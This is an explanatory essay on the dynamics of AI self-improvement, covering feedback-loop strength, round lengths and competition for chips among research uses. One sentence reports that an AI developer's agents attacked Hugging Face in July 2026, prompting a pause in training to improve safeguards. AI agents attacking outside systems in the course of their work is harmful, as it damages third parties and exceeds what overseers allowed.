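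In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows where r comes from in a common economic model. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the amount of research labour. In that case

r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is at most 1, and lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Having AI systems do all the work isn't enough for an explosion. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If β is only 0.4, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

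### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop while people still do part of the research. They ask whether progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. This requires

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency rises for a given proportional rise in research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the researchers set the return to 1. They measure AI ability on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, where tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. To sustain the loop, those 7 points would have to triple research effort in turn, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

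Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. At that rate, 7 points would not double research effort, so the acceleration would fade without more people or chips. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be strengthening. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

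This conclusion depends heavily on the efficiency estimate used. The tripling of efficiency comes from a study of pre-training alone, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year. Putting that figure into the same formula, with research effort still tripling, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which would mean the loop is already strong enough.

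Another of their methods suggests the opposite. It estimates the effect of ability on research as γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to inference and γ measures how far a more capable model can replace more copies of a weaker one. Villalobos and Atkinson's older work on the trade-off between training and inference implies a γ of between 0.15 and 0.3. The loop would then reach the 15 per cent threshold only if inference took between half and all of research spending.

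No company has published its share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That part can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The value of γ may also be out of date, because Villalobos and Atkinson studied models that predate reasoning models. Under the two methods, the loop could therefore be far below the threshold, just below it, or already past it.

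*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds that measuring one laboratory may miss part of the feedback. Suppose each improvement at a laboratory leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at its only rival, which benefits from published papers and departing staff. If the rival's improvements spread in the same way, the combined factor is 1.1. Gains would then grow from round to round across the two laboratories, although they would shrink at either one alone.

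### Why the length of a round matters

Real improvements arrive in rounds, because someone has to think of each one, test it, build it into a system and deploy that system before it can help with the next. The growth equation leaves out this delay because its feedback is continuous, so each improvement starts helping with the next immediately.

Ord's August 2026 essay for Forethought shows that this delay, the generation time, changes what kinds of growth are possible. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve can finish in a year. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't have a vertical asymptote, where it would become infinite by a particular date.

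For an asymptote, the rounds have to get shorter so quickly that an unlimited number fit into a limited time. Ord proves that two conditions must both hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- the gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total

Rounds that shrink towards zero produce an asymptote only if their total time is finite. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on add up to an unlimited time, so there is no asymptote. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years, so even a fixed gain per round would produce an asymptote.

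Ord illustrates this with an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems design computer chips, and every doubling of chip speed halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and an infinite number of doublings finish within four years. But if the factory needs at least three months to produce a new chip, the doublings would settle at four a year. Speed would then grow 16-fold annually, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

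Burtsev finds a similar limit with a different model. If each improvement leads to further improvements 1.5 times as large, and a full development cycle takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Adding researchers or chips can bring growth closer to that limit but can't push it past the limit unless the cycle gets shorter.

Ord expects generation times to fall as machines replace people, and then to stop falling. Growth would speed up during this transition, then continue at a faster exponential rate until it reached limits on ability. He doesn't find this especially reassuring, because even a tenfold speedup in AI research would mean a decade of progress every year.

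His result also makes the test by Cunningham and colleagues harder to interpret. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the whole future of the loop, so a measurement over a year or two can't settle it. A strong loop may weaken as it runs out of ways to shorten its rounds, and a weak one may get stronger. Cunningham and colleagues make a more modest claim about whether progress is accelerating now, and they accept that the loop's strength can change.

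### How long each kind of round takes

Ord gives rough times for a few loops, from seconds for rewriting a harness to decades for inventing a new way to manufacture chips. The companies don't routinely publish their generation times, and he suggests requiring them to. The table combines his figures with estimates calculated from numbers in earlier sections.

| Loop | Rough time for a round | Main obstacle to repeating it |
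|---|---|---|
| An agent rewriting its own harness | seconds | the model stays the same |
| AlphaGo Zero's self-play | 50 minutes | the network eventually stops learning |
| Self-training on short answers | half an hour, plus checking and training | too few useful new problems |
| RL on very long tasks | 8 hours or more per update | the model writes tokens in sequence |
| A new pre-trained model | months | a long training run |
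| A new way of making chips | decades | new machines and factories |

AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in its 40-day run. At 25,000 games per round, that is about 1,160 rounds, or roughly one round every 50 minutes. Even with such short rounds, its performance reached a plateau. It did not meet Ord's condition on gains, because the network improved less and less in later rounds.

A round of self-training on short answers could also be fast. Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell chips implies that 1,000 of them could generate a million answers of 10,000 tokens each in about half an hour. If a program can check the answers, the developer could train on them and start the next round within days. If people have to check them, the checking determines how long each round takes, and faster chips hardly help.

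In RL on short answers, each update takes little time. But an agent that writes a million tokens on one task, at 35 tokens a second, needs nearly eight hours to finish. A thousand updates, each waiting for a new set of attempts, would take about 11 months. More chips would allow more attempts at once but wouldn't make any single attempt finish sooner. The developer could reduce the wait by generating tokens faster, choosing shorter tasks, or training on attempts from a slightly outdated model, but RL will still tend to slow down as tasks get longer.

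Pre-training takes much longer and can delay the benefits of gains that agents found quickly. AlphaEvolve can improve a kernel in days, but the faster kernel speeds up Gemini's training only in the next run. AlphaEvolve itself benefits only when that run produces a better Gemini. Suppose a company spends six months on research for a new model and three months training it. If agents cut the research time to zero, each round would still take three months, so the loop would run only three times as fast.

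People can also lengthen a round deliberately. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved its safeguards. If agents make the technical work much faster, such pauses will take a larger share of each round, and companies will have more reason to shorten the pauses.

Longer reasoning completes a round of self-improvement only if the developer keeps something from it that improves later work, whether weights, data, code or a better harness. The harness is the easiest of these to keep, but improving it alone may bring only limited gains. Ord expects an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own harness to make some improvements and then stall, because the underlying model never changes.

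### Competing for the same chips

A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among serving customers, training new models, running experiments and running the agents that do research. Cunningham and colleagues report Epoch AI's estimate that 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, with the other 90 per cent going to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model's weights. These figures leave out the chips that served customers.

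If most research compute already goes to experiments, agents may lack the compute to test a thousand new ideas. How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace experiments. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research spending and experiments for the rest. The table shows how much research output would rise if labour increased and the compute for experiments stayed the same.

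| Increase in research labour | If labour can partly replace experiments | If research needs both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 times | 4.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 1.5 times |

The middle column multiplies labour^(1/3) by experiments^(2/3). The last column uses 1/R = (1/3)/L + (2/3)/E, where R is output, L is labour and E is experiments, each starting at 1. In the last column, adding labour alone cannot raise output by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one direct attempt to measure the relationship, and it was inconclusive, so we can't tell from the existing data which column is closer to the truth.

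Optimists argue that good researchers waste fewer experiments. Agents could find bugs before a run starts, predict which ideas will fail, and stop unpromising runs early. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments.

But small experiments may not reveal what works in the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas help mainly in large models, researchers have to test them on large models, and useful experiments will need more compute as the models grow. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other delays. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had far more chips than the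 year before, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

Companies can move chips quickly between uses. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, compute for RL on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. Compute for other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction, so the total hardly changed. A company could similarly move chips from serving customers to running experiments if it expected research to pay better.

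But serving customers also pays for research. Cunningham and colleagues include this as another feedback loop, in which better models bring in more money and the money buys more compute. This could loosen the limit on experiments, but each cycle takes longer than a cycle of software improvement because it requires manufacturing chips and building data centres.
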